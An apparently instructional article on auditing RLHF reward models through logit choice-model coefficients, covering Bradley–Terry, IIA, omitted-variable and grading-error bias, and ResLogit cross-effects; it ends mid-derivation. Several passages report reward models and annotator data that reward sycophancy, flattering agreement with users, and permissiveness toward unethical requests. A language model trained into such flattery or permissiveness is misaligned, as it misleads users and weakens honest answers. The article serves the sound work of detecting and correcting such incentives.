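# Auditing reward models through logit coefficients when a neural network adds cross-effects

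## Logit choice models, coefficients and reward models

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a limited set, such as a way of travelling to work or the better of two answers from a chatbot. An analyst records the options, their properties and the choices people made, and then estimates how much each property influenced those choices. Psychologists developed the first versions in the 1920s, and economists took them up around 1960. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* recounts how Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on these models, used one to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it existed.

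The logit model, the standard choice model, gives each property of an option a coefficient, a single number whose sign and size are easy to read. Such coefficients appeal to auditors of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores well. Most reward models are neural networks and have no such coefficients. Hybrids such as *ResLogit* (Wong and Farooq, 2019) keep the logit coefficients and add a neural network through which the options affect one another. What an auditor can still learn from a hybrid's coefficients depends on what they meant in the plain logit model, so the plain model comes first.

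### Utility and the logit formula

Each option i has a utility Uᵢ, and people choose the option with the highest utility. The analyst observes only part of what goes into it, and so writes it as two pieces:

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

The x's are named attributes, which are properties a person can define and measure, such as price, length or agreement with the user. The β's are their coefficients. V is the linear part, and ε is a random error that stands for everything the analyst did not record.

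The error term can represent differences in taste between people, so it does not imply that each person chooses erratically. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person draws a new utility for each choice. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that this is formally the same as drawing people at random from a population in which everyone has fixed but different tastes. Preference data for language models usually come from many annotators, so some of the noise in them is disagreement between annotators.

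The logit model gets from utilities to probabilities by assuming that the errors are independent across options and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative probability exp(−exp(−ε)). The probabilities then follow from two properties of this distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, which has a simple formula, and the largest of several utilities with Gumbel errors also has a Gumbel error.

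With two options, a person chooses option 1 when V₁ + ε₁ exceeds V₂ + ε₂, that is, when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than V₁ − V₂. By the first property this happens with probability

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂))) = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)).

For more than two options, Stathopoulos, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, uses a neat trick. Roll all the rivals of option 1 into one composite option, "anything but option 1", whose utility is the largest among them. By the second property the composite behaves like a single option with V* = ln(exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_J)). Put V* into the two-option formula and the logarithm cancels:

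P(1) = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V_J)).

The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of V, the option's utility without the error term. McFadden reports that if the errors are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution gives this result (he calls it the Weibull, a name others now use for a different distribution).

Analysts fit the coefficients by maximum likelihood, finding the β's that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood of the linear logit has a single peak, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower one. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, write the logit model as a neural network with one layer, a softmax output and a cross-entropy loss. Minimising that loss is the same as maximising the likelihood.

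### An example with three attributes

Suppose annotators compare a chatbot's answers, and an analyst scores each answer on accuracy, agreement with the user and length. The fitted coefficients are 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for agreement and 0.2 for length. Answer A is accurate, short and disagrees with the user: its attributes are (1, 0, 0). Answer B is inaccurate but long and agreeable: (0, 1, 1). Then

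V_A = 1.0 × 1 = 1.0

V_B = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574.

Annotators prefer the accurate answer only 57 times in 100. The ratio of two coefficients also gives the rate at which one attribute substitutes for another. Dividing the agreement coefficient by the accuracy coefficient gives a trade-off ratio of 0.5, so one unit of agreement makes up for half a unit of accuracy. Transport economists use the same calculation to find the value of time, which is how much travellers will pay for a shorter trip.

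Length has the smallest of the three coefficients, but it could still determine which response annotators are more likely to prefer. If B is two units longer, its utility rises to 1.1 and annotators prefer it with probability 0.525. A language model in training can add length far more easily than accuracy.

### Differences and scale

Adding 10 to the utility of both answers does not change the probability, because the formula contains only V_A − V_B. Utility has no natural zero, as TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory* puts it. Any term that is the same for every option therefore cancels. Stathopoulos gives the example of a traveller's income, which cancels if it has the same coefficient in the utilities of car, bus and train. The difficulty of a prompt cancels in the same way when two answers to it are compared, so no number of comparisons will yield a coefficient for it.

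The scale of utility is also arbitrary. A Gumbel distribution has a scale parameter μ and a variance of π²/(6μ²), as TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* sets out. Including μ in the choice formula turns every V into μV and every coefficient β into μβ. In *Choice with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire concludes that the data identify only the products μβ, meaning that enough data would determine these products but not μ or β separately. Large coefficients with high-variance errors predict exactly the same choices as proportionally smaller coefficients with low-variance errors. Analysts therefore set μ to 1 by convention, which fixes the error variance at about 1.64 and expresses every coefficient relative to it.

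The convention is harmless within one dataset but can mislead when coefficients are compared between datasets. Suppose a second group of annotators has the same tastes as the first but works carelessly, so that the standard deviation of its errors is twice as large. The fitted coefficients are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and the probability of preferring A falls to 0.537. The second group cares just as much about flattery relative to accuracy, since the ratio is still 0.5, but an auditor who compared the two models might conclude that it cares half as much about flattery.

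A coefficient also depends on the unit of its attribute. In Stathopoulos's example, the coefficient for travel time in hours is 60 times the coefficient in minutes, in an otherwise identical model. If one unit of length in the running example is a hundred words, then 0.2 per unit is 0.002 per word, and the smaller figure doesn't mean that length is unimportant.

### Reward models as two-option logits

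In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for RLHF, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Recent recipes have many more stages and also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct, but still use learned reward models for qualities that a program can't check.

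The usual formula for fitting the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to estimate the strength of players from the results of their games:

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Here r is the reward, and replacing it with V gives the two-option logit derived above. Koyejo presents the two as one model and tells students to read "utility" in choice modelling as "reward" in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also identifies the training loss as maximum likelihood for a choice model. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that launched RLHF already justified the formula as a special case of a choice rule due to the psychologists Luce and Shepard, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes. The same reasoning with normally distributed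 errors instead of Gumbel errors leads to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025).

In a linear logit, r would be a sum of named attributes, each multiplied by a coefficient. In a typical reward model, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes it, a neural network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a "score head" turns the embedding into a single reward. Even when the score head is linear, its weights apply to embedding coordinates that nobody has named. The model may well favour agreeable answers, but it has no coefficient labelled "agreement" that an auditor could look up.

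The points about differences, scale and pooled annotators in logit models also apply to reward models. A reward of 3.2 means nothing alone, and the rewards of two separately trained models are not on the same scale. When annotators disagree, a single reward function is a kind of average, and the survey for economists warns that it can act as a hidden rule for deciding whose preferences count. A coefficient of 0.5 on agreement may describe a group in which half the annotators like flattery a good deal and the rest do not care for it at all.

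### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit probabilities of options A and B have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other, so the odds of A against B are exp(V_A − V_B). These odds satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) defines IIA to mean that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends neither on the attributes of a third option nor on whether the third option is available.

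Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is convenient because, as Hausman and McFadden note, it lets an analyst estimate the model from two-option choices alone and then apply it to larger sets. Reward modelling relies on the same property, since annotators compare responses in pairs and the reward model then ranks responses that no annotator saw side by side.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives can also be false. If commuters choose between a car and a blue bus with equal utility, each gets half of the trips. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. The three exponentials in the logit formula are equal, so each option gets one third, which cuts the car's share from one half. A sensible forecast would leave the car at one half and give each bus one quarter. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, and McFadden illustrated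 it with a pony and two bicycles. The sensible shares are again one half for the pony and one quarter for each bicycle, because people who prefer the pony to one bicycle will also prefer it to the other.

The red-bus/blue-bus problem is common in text because any message has countless near-equivalents. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates it with the one-word messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to the options should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but preference models that assume IIA imply that it does. In the running example, annotators choose B over A with probability 0.426. If a third answer merely rewords A and also has utility 1.0, B's probability under the logit model falls to 0.270, although annotators have no new reason to dislike B. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this insensitivity to context among the limitations of Bradley–Terry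 rewards, since a response gets the same reward regardless of the alternatives shown with it.

A false IIA assumption can distort a logit model's coefficients as well as its forecasts. Hausman and McFadden fitted a logit model to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. They then dropped the "none" option and refitted the model to the households with dryers. Under IIA the coefficients should have stayed roughly the same. The coefficient on purchase cost did, but the one on running cost almost tripled. The ratio of the two gives the interest rate at which households discount future savings, which fell from about 120% a year to about 40%. The test decisively rejected the logit model, though they caution that badly chosen variables, rather than a failure of IIA, could have caused the rejection. Both cost coefficients stayed negative throughout, so an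 auditor could safely have reported that higher prices put people off, but an estimate of how households trade purchase cost against running cost would have been out by a factor of three.

### The mother logit

One way to avoid IIA is to let the coefficients vary from person to person, which gives the mixed logit. The pony-lovers then stay with the pony because their own coefficients favour it. McFadden and Train (2000) prove in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, mixed logits can approximate any model in which people maximise a random utility as closely as one likes.

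McFadden's other route, which dates from the 1970s, is more radical. Keep the logit formula, but let the utility of each option depend on the attributes of every option:

P(i) = exp(Wᵢ) / (exp(W₁) + … + exp(W_J)), where Wᵢ depends on x₁, x₂, …, x_J.

Economists call this the universal or "mother" logit, since practically any choice model is a special case of it or close to one. A cross-effect is the change in one option's utility caused by the presence or attributes of another. A single cross-effect corrects the bus example. If all three options start with a utility of zero and each bus loses ln 2 (about 0.69) whenever the other is running, the exponentials become 1, ½ and ½. The probabilities are then one half for the non-bus option and one quarter for each bus. ResLogit belongs to this family and uses a neural network to learn the cross-effects. Wong and Farooq also test it on the two-bus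 example.

In a random utility model whose utilities do not depend on the menu, a new option can take choices away from the existing ones but cannot add to them, because a person who picks A out of three answers would also pick A if one of the other two were missing. A mother logit does not have this restriction. Suppose that a very poor third answer, with utility −2, makes A look better by comparison and raises A's utility by 0.5. Adding that answer then raises A's probability from 0.574 to 0.676. Real people do respond to decoys this way, which is an argument for the model. But McFadden and Train warn that a mother logit need not be consistent with random utility maximisation, and Hausman and McFadden find it hard to interpret as anything more than a flexible approximation.

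For that reason economists long used it mainly to check whether an ordinary logit was adequate. In the test described by Small (1988) in *Approximate Generalized Extreme Value Models of Discrete Choice*, the analyst adds to an ordinary logit a "pseudovariable" whose value for one option depends on the traits of the others. If the ordinary logit is right, the pseudovariable's coefficient should be indistinguishable from zero. An auditor of a hybrid model needs more than this test, because the cross-effects stay in the model and the auditor has to interpret the coefficients with them present.

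### Four audit claims

An auditor might want to use a coefficient to make four kinds of statement: about its sign, its size, its trade-off ratio with another coefficient, or the absence of any effect. Some of these statements require stronger assumptions about the model than others, even before a neural network is added.

| Audit claim | Running example | If the error's scale changes | If the attribute's unit changes |
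|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Agreement raises utility | Holds | Holds |
| Size | One unit of agreement multiplies the odds by 1.65 | Changes by an unknown factor | Changes by a known factor |
| Trade-off ratio | One unit of agreement makes up for 0.5 units of accuracy | Holds | Changes by a known factor |
| Absence | A coefficient of zero on length, had the fit given one | Holds | Holds |

For a reward model, a positive coefficient on agreement would mean that, of two responses equal in accuracy and length, the one that agrees with the user scores higher. Training on that reward pushes the language model towards telling people what they want to hear. The coefficient's sign shows the direction of this push but not its strength.

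The size of a coefficient measures how strongly a feature affects preference. A coefficient of 0.5 on agreement multiplies the odds that a response is preferred by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, for each extra unit of agreement. This is useful for describing one reward model on one set of comparisons, but it is a poor way to rank different reward models by sycophancy because careless annotation also affects the scale of the coefficients.

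The trade-off ratio is probably the number an auditor wants most. Hardly anyone objects to a reward model that favours agreeable answers when all else is equal, but people do worry about how much accuracy can be lost for a gain in agreement. A ratio of 0.5 means that a response can lose half a unit of accuracy, gain one unit of agreement and keep the same score. As the clothes dryer example shows, the ratio can be badly wrong even when both coefficients have the right sign.

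The claim regulators and developers would most like to make is that a reward model ignores some attribute, such as the user's nationality, but this is also the easiest claim to get wrong. An estimate near zero may only reflect too little data, or the attribute may raise utility on some prompts and lower it on others. If length adds 0.4 to utility on requests for an explanation and subtracts 0.4 on requests for a date, a model with one coefficient for length can yield an estimate of roughly zero even though length matters on every prompt.

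All four claims also depend on the form of the model. In *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning*, van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2022) stress that the parameters of a theory-driven choice model are meaningful only if the model is assumed to be correct. In a purely linear utility, a coefficient is the total effect of its attribute. When a neural term is added, the total effect is the coefficient plus the change in the neural term per unit change in the attribute, as Sifringer and colleagues show by differentiating the two parts separately. If the neural term subtracts 0.6 for each unit of agreement, the total effect of agreement is −0.1, even though its coefficient is still +0.5.

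## Fitting a purely linear utility first

An auditor who wants readable coefficients should first fit a purely linear utility and use it as the benchmark for more complex models. If it predicts choices nearly as well as a neural reward model does, adding a neural term would do little to improve its predictions.

### Three targets for an audit

A coefficient's meaning depends on whether "what is being rewarded" refers to the human preference data, a trained reward model, or a reward that is a weighted sum of named attributes.

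A coefficient fitted to the preference data describes what annotators tended to choose rather than how any particular reward model behaves, since the model may have missed some of their habits and exaggerated others.

To audit a finished reward model, the auditor approximates it with named attributes and needs no annotators, because the model scores any response on request. The auditor regresses the difference in reward between two responses on their attributes:

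r₁ − r₂ ≈ β₁Δx₁ + β₂Δx₂ + …

Here Δx is the attribute's value in response 1 minus its value in response 2. Human choices contain noise that no model can predict, but a reward model normally gives a response the same score every time. Anything this regression fails to explain is therefore something the reward model responds to that the named attributes miss or mismeasure.

When the reward is linear by construction, the coefficients involve no approximation. The remaining doubt is whether the attribute scores measure what their names describe.

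### From pairs of responses to coefficients

The auditor first chooses attributes and measures them in every response. A program can count words or list items, but qualities such as accuracy need a judge, which is usually another language model. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a program to compute length, readability and formatting, and a language model to grade qualities such as coherence, factual accuracy and creativity. To make each grade more stable, the method averages the scores from the grader's 20 most probable replies, weighted by probability.

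Sycophancy is harder to grade, because a response that praises the user's poem may be accurate. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) give the grader a fresh response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The grader then scores how much the model's judgement differs between the two responses.

A list of attributes written in advance includes only those somebody thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) learns the list from the data instead. The researchers embed both responses in each pair, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network represents each difference as 32 features, of which only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description of it, such as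 "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 held-out pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with its values.

Next the auditor subtracts one response's attributes from the other's. An attribute that never differs within a pair cancels out, so the way developers generate responses limits what an audit can find. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Annotators for both had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ largely in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from a single model asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ more in topic and outlook. A missing coefficient in either dataset may mean only that the paired responses didn't differ in that attribute.

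Dividing each difference by its standard deviation makes the coefficients easier to compare, since each one then gives the effect of a typical difference instead of one word or one list item. But standardised coefficients depend on how varied the responses are. Suppose annotators in two datasets have identical tastes, and each extra word adds 0.002 to utility. The standardised coefficient is 0.3 if length differences have a standard deviation of 150 words, but 0.1 if the standard deviation is 50 words. An auditor who wants a trade-off ratio in natural units has to undo the standardisation.

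With differences as inputs, the two-option logit is an ordinary logistic regression. Movva and colleagues fit

P(response 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ))),

where z is one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count and α absorbs any habit of picking whichever response comes first. Besides β, they report the change in win rate, which is the average change in the predicted probability when the feature favours one response instead of the other. They fit a separate regression for each feature, so length is the only other attribute they hold constant.

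Finally, the auditor predicts choices left out of the fit and compares the results with those of a neural reward model trained on the same data. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the winner. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random pair in which response 1 won gets a higher prediction than a random pair in which it lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

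### What annotators reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues carried out an early audit of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label the features of responses in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences, and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to those features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. The regression predicted the preferred response correctly in 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a neural preference model with 52 billion parameters.

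Movva and colleagues extended the approach to seven datasets and found that even the signs of coefficients vary between them. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between answers from two anonymous models, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, whereas in HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An auditor can therefore report the sign of a preference for one dataset but not for "human preferences" in general, and developers who mix datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

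A coefficient can also have the right sign in the data and still cause a reward model to score responses badly. Community Alignment's annotators marked down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability by 34 points, although three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest they disliked this emphasis because it was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant.

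The refusal result shows that a pattern an audit finds in the data can carry over to a reward model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the rest of the benchmark.

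They also measured how much annotators disagree. In Community Alignment, the coefficient on prose instead of bulleted lists averages −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose.

### Finished reward models and linear rewards

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, approximate a finished reward model by a short weighted sum of objectives described in words. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs copies of a language model saved at several stages of training on the reward. Another language model proposes objectives based on how the responses changed. The algorithm selects the objective that most reduces the squared error in predicting the reward, and checks that it is interpretable and changes predictably over training. It then searches for the next objective among the prompts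 where the sum still predicts the reward worst.

In a representative run on an open reward model for helpfulness, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to length and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. An auditor would want to know about the permissiveness, but a single run could miss it. Chen and colleagues ran the method 34 times on this reward model and found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of runs, so one run that finds none is weak evidence that a reward model has none. A fixed list of 15 attributes revealed a misaligned objective in 44.1% of runs, and a simpler method that uses one random sample of responses never did.

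Chen and colleagues report that their approximations capture over 90% of reward behaviour. To calculate this, they train one language model on the approximation and another on the real reward, then divide the real reward earned by the first by that earned by the second. The result doesn't measure how much of the variation in scores the weights explain. Two models can also earn similar rewards in different ways. When people saw a response from the original model and picked the most similar of four alternatives, they chose the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, more often than any of the other three, but chance alone would give 25%.

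In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) search for written grading instructions that make a language-model judge agree with a reward model. Instructions trained on the reward model's labels reached a held-out accuracy of about 76%, compared with about 64% for those trained on users' own votes, probably because the reward model smooths out the noise in the votes. For one of the two groups of users they studied, the instructions midway through training contained explicit weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy, with adjustments for creative or sensitive prompts. Later instructions were more accurate, but most of them dropped the weights and left the judge to balance the criteria, which made them less useful for auditing coefficients.

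Gaebler and colleagues avoid approximation by making the reward linear. They turn the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 gradable behaviours and use the 89 that vary enough in their experiments or that they want to adjust. A language model ranks candidate responses by how well they fit the constitution. They then fit the reward's weights to these rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices from the remaining options.

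The weight on sycophancy was positive when Google's Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero with Qwen3 14B and negative with GPT-OSS 20B. The reward is only this weighted sum, so an auditor can see the unwanted incentive and a developer can reverse it. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Other designs put readable weights inside a neural reward model, where they are harder to interpret.

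### Omitted attributes

LMArena's ratings show how much one coefficient can depend on what else is in the regression. The site, then called Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit with one strength coefficient per model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) added four style attributes of the answers to the fit: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The style coefficients, on normalised differences, were as follows.

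| Attribute | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold passages | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient on lists by 72%. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient on lists also reflects voters' preference for longer answers. All the coefficients stay positive, but the trade-off ratio between lists and headers falls from 2.5 to 1.3.

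In an ordinary regression the size of this bias has a simple formula, which a logit follows approximately:

fitted coefficient ≈ true coefficient + (coefficient of the omitted attribute) × (its average change per unit of the included one).

In the running example, accuracy has a coefficient of 1.0 and agreement has 0.5. Suppose the auditor leaves accuracy out, and each extra unit of agreement goes with 0.7 units less accuracy. Agreement then gets a coefficient of about 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the auditor would report that annotators dislike agreement when they actually like it.

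In a logit, leaving out an attribute that is unrelated to the others does less harm than leaving out a related one. The omitted attribute's influence joins the error term, which shrinks all the other coefficients, as careless annotation does, but leaves their signs and trade-off ratios unchanged. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a variance of about 3.29. If accuracy differences have a standard deviation of 2, omitting accuracy adds 4 to that variance, and the remaining coefficients shrink by a factor of roughly √(3.29/7.29), or 0.67.

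No list of controls is complete. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also controls for loading time, presumably because users may favour whichever answer appears sooner. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that an unmeasured feature, such as a worked explanation in answer to a reasoning question, may raise both length and quality. The coefficient on length would then include some of the explanation's value.

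The same problem may explain an apparent conflict over formatting. LMSYS called the effects of formatting second-order, whereas Movva and colleagues find that Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) adds 19 points to the win rate on LMArena with length held constant. Their regression omits the strength of each language model, which LMSYS's includes. If the better models also format more heavily, their estimate for formatting includes some of the effect of those models' other merits. The two analyses also use different votes, and Movva and colleagues exclude questions with objectively correct answers. An auditor could try both specifications, since LMArena has released its rating code (*Arena-Rank*) and a public dataset of votes.

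Another drawback of excluding questions with correct answers is that Movva and colleagues' audit provides little evidence about the trade-off ratio between agreement and accuracy. They exclude these questions because correctness may dominate the choices on them and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

### Attributes measured with error

A program counts words exactly, but a language model makes mistakes when grading accuracy. Random mistakes in measuring an attribute pull its coefficient towards zero and distort the coefficients of any correlated attributes, including those measured perfectly.

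Suppose accuracy and length are both standardised and have a correlation of ρ, and the grader's random errors have a variance of s². In an ordinary regression, accuracy keeps a fraction

a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + s²)

of its coefficient, and length gains ρ(1 − a) times the true coefficient of accuracy. A logit behaves in much the same way, with some additional shrinkage. Take true coefficients of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for length, a correlation of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.5. Then a is 0.6, so accuracy falls to 0.6 and length rises to 0.4. The trade-off ratio of length to accuracy has more than tripled, from 0.2 to 0.67.

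Even if annotators did not care about length, the same calculation would give it a coefficient of 0.2. Collecting more comparisons would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong figure. An apparent bias towards long answers may partly be a preference for accurate answers that the grader failed to recognise as accurate.

Graders' mistakes can also be systematic. A grader biased towards flattery will give agreeable answers higher marks for accuracy, so the accuracy coefficient will include some of the effect of agreement. Gaebler and colleagues used the same language model to grade the behaviours and rank the responses, so any quirk of that model could affect both sides of the regression. They acknowledge that grading error can affect the reward estimates, and attribute part of the sycophancy that remained under heavy penalties to imprecise grades. Averaging several rounds of grading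 would reduce the random part of the error but not a bias shared across rounds.

A learned feature's name can also be wrong. In Movva and colleagues' study, the correlation between a feature's values and the labels based on its description averages only 0.33, though this is well above the 0.13 for principal components, a standard way of summarising embeddings. The coefficient applies to the number the autoencoder computed, and the description is a rough guide to that number. Movva and colleagues advise reading examples across the feature's range before drawing conclusions.

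### Correlated attributes, curvature and interactions

The effects of two attributes can be hard to separate even when the auditor has measured both perfectly. If length and list count have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be without the correlation. The data may show clearly that annotators like long answers with many lists, but not whether they like the length or the lists.

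Claiming that an attribute has no effect is especially risky when attributes are correlated. Movva and colleagues took their ten strongest features from each of five datasets, and 43 of the 50 had significant coefficients. When they added 50 features found by a rival method, Inverse Constitutional AI, only 34 of their own stayed significant. The other nine lost significance because the new features overlapped with them and accounted for some of their predictive power, not because annotators had become indifferent to them.

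Curvature is another source of error. A linear utility gives the thousandth word the same value as the tenth, which is implausible. LMSYS deals with this by dividing the difference in length by the total length of the two answers. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) then count as very different, while answers of 500 and 520 count as nearly equal.

This fix introduces a cross-effect, because it makes the value of an answer's length depend on the answer it is compared with. For answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, LMSYS's measure puts the second 0.333 above the first and the third 0.333 above the second, but the third only 0.6 above the first. If each answer had its own fixed utility for length, the last difference would be the sum of the other two, 0.667. The usual style-controlled rating is therefore already slightly outside the purely linear model.

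A single coefficient also averages over interactions, in which an attribute's effect depends on another attribute or on the prompt. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports this pattern in HH-RLHF, where length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt each have a weak effect alone but influence preferences through their interactions. An auditor can add interactions by hand, for example by multiplying refusal by a score for how dangerous the request is, but 89 attributes form 3,916 possible pairs.

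### How much accuracy the linear model gives up

Movva and colleagues measured the performance gap between named features and a full reward model on five datasets. The full reward model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. An 8-billion-parameter version did only slightly better. They also fitted a linear model to the 1,536 unnamed coordinates of the embeddings from which the features came. The table shows the held-out AUC of each model. The last column shows the named features' improvement over guessing as a share of the full model's improvement.

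| Dataset | Named features | Embedding coordinates | Full reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average AUC is 0.672 for the named features and 0.766 for the full reward model, a gap of 0.094. About a third of the gap is between the named features and the embeddings, and comes from describing each pair by a few nameable differences. The other two thirds is between the embeddings and the full reward model, which reads the prompt and response directly and need not be linear in any set of features.

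Some of that larger part comes from interactions with the prompt. Adding terms that combine prompt and response raised the embedding model's AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, about a fifth of the gap to the full model. Across datasets, the average improvement was less than 0.01.

A large gap does not prove that a linear utility is the wrong form, because better attributes may close much of it. Sharma and colleagues' regression came within about a percentage point of a neural preference model on HH-RLHF, the dataset where Movva and colleagues' features do worst. The comparison is loose, because Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness portion of the data and measured accuracy instead of AUC. Gaebler and colleagues' results also give some support to a linear utility. When Gemma or Qwen did the grading and ranking, their linear reward agreed with neural reward models about as well as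 those models agreed with one another on prompts that set helpfulness against harm. With GPT-OSS in that role, the rank correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower on other kinds of prompt.

Named attributes can also improve on a full reward model's predictions. Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. Adding their four named attributes, with interactions, raised the best result to 0.84. All four can be computed from the text, so the neural models had failed to extract information it contained.

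The choice of neural term depends on what causes the gap. A network that receives only the named attributes can learn curvature, interactions and cross-effects, but it cannot recover an attribute that nobody measured. A network that receives the whole text can recover it, but can also relearn agreement or length, so that their coefficients no longer capture their full effect. On LMArena, where the gap is 0.016, an auditor has little reason to accept that risk. On HH-RLHF, the gap is 0.202, and the named attributes leave most of the predictable variation in annotators' choices unexplained.

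## Adding cross-effects with a residual network

ResLogit's network receives only one number per option, the linear utility V, not the text or the named attributes. It can use these numbers to let options affect one another, but it cannot learn anything new about an individual attribute. Wong and Farooq conclude that ResLogit predicts better than a plain logit and is about as easy to interpret. Their results support the claim about prediction. Trade-off ratios between an option's own attributes are about as easy to interpret as in a plain logit, but the signs and sizes of coefficients often are not.

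### How the network adjusts a utility

ResLogit writes the utility of option i as Vᵢ + gᵢ + εᵢ, where g is the neural term. With one layer,

gᵢ = −ln(1 + exp((θV)ᵢ)), where (θV)ᵢ = θᵢ₁V₁ + θᵢ₂V₂ + … + θᵢ_J V_J.

Here θ is a matrix of learned weights with a row and a column for each option. The entry θᵢⱼ controls how option j's utility affects option i's, and the diagonal entry θᵢᵢ feeds option i's utility back into itself. This layout suits options with fixed identities, such as car and bus, better than two unlabelled responses to a prompt.

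In the logit formula, the neural term multiplies exp(Vᵢ) by 1/(1 + exp((θV)ᵢ)), a number between 0 and 1. An option whose row of θ is all zeros has a multiplier of one half. Compared with that neutral case, one layer can at most double an option's exponential but can shrink it almost to zero.

Further layers repeat the adjustment. Starting from h⁽⁰⁾ = V, layer m computes

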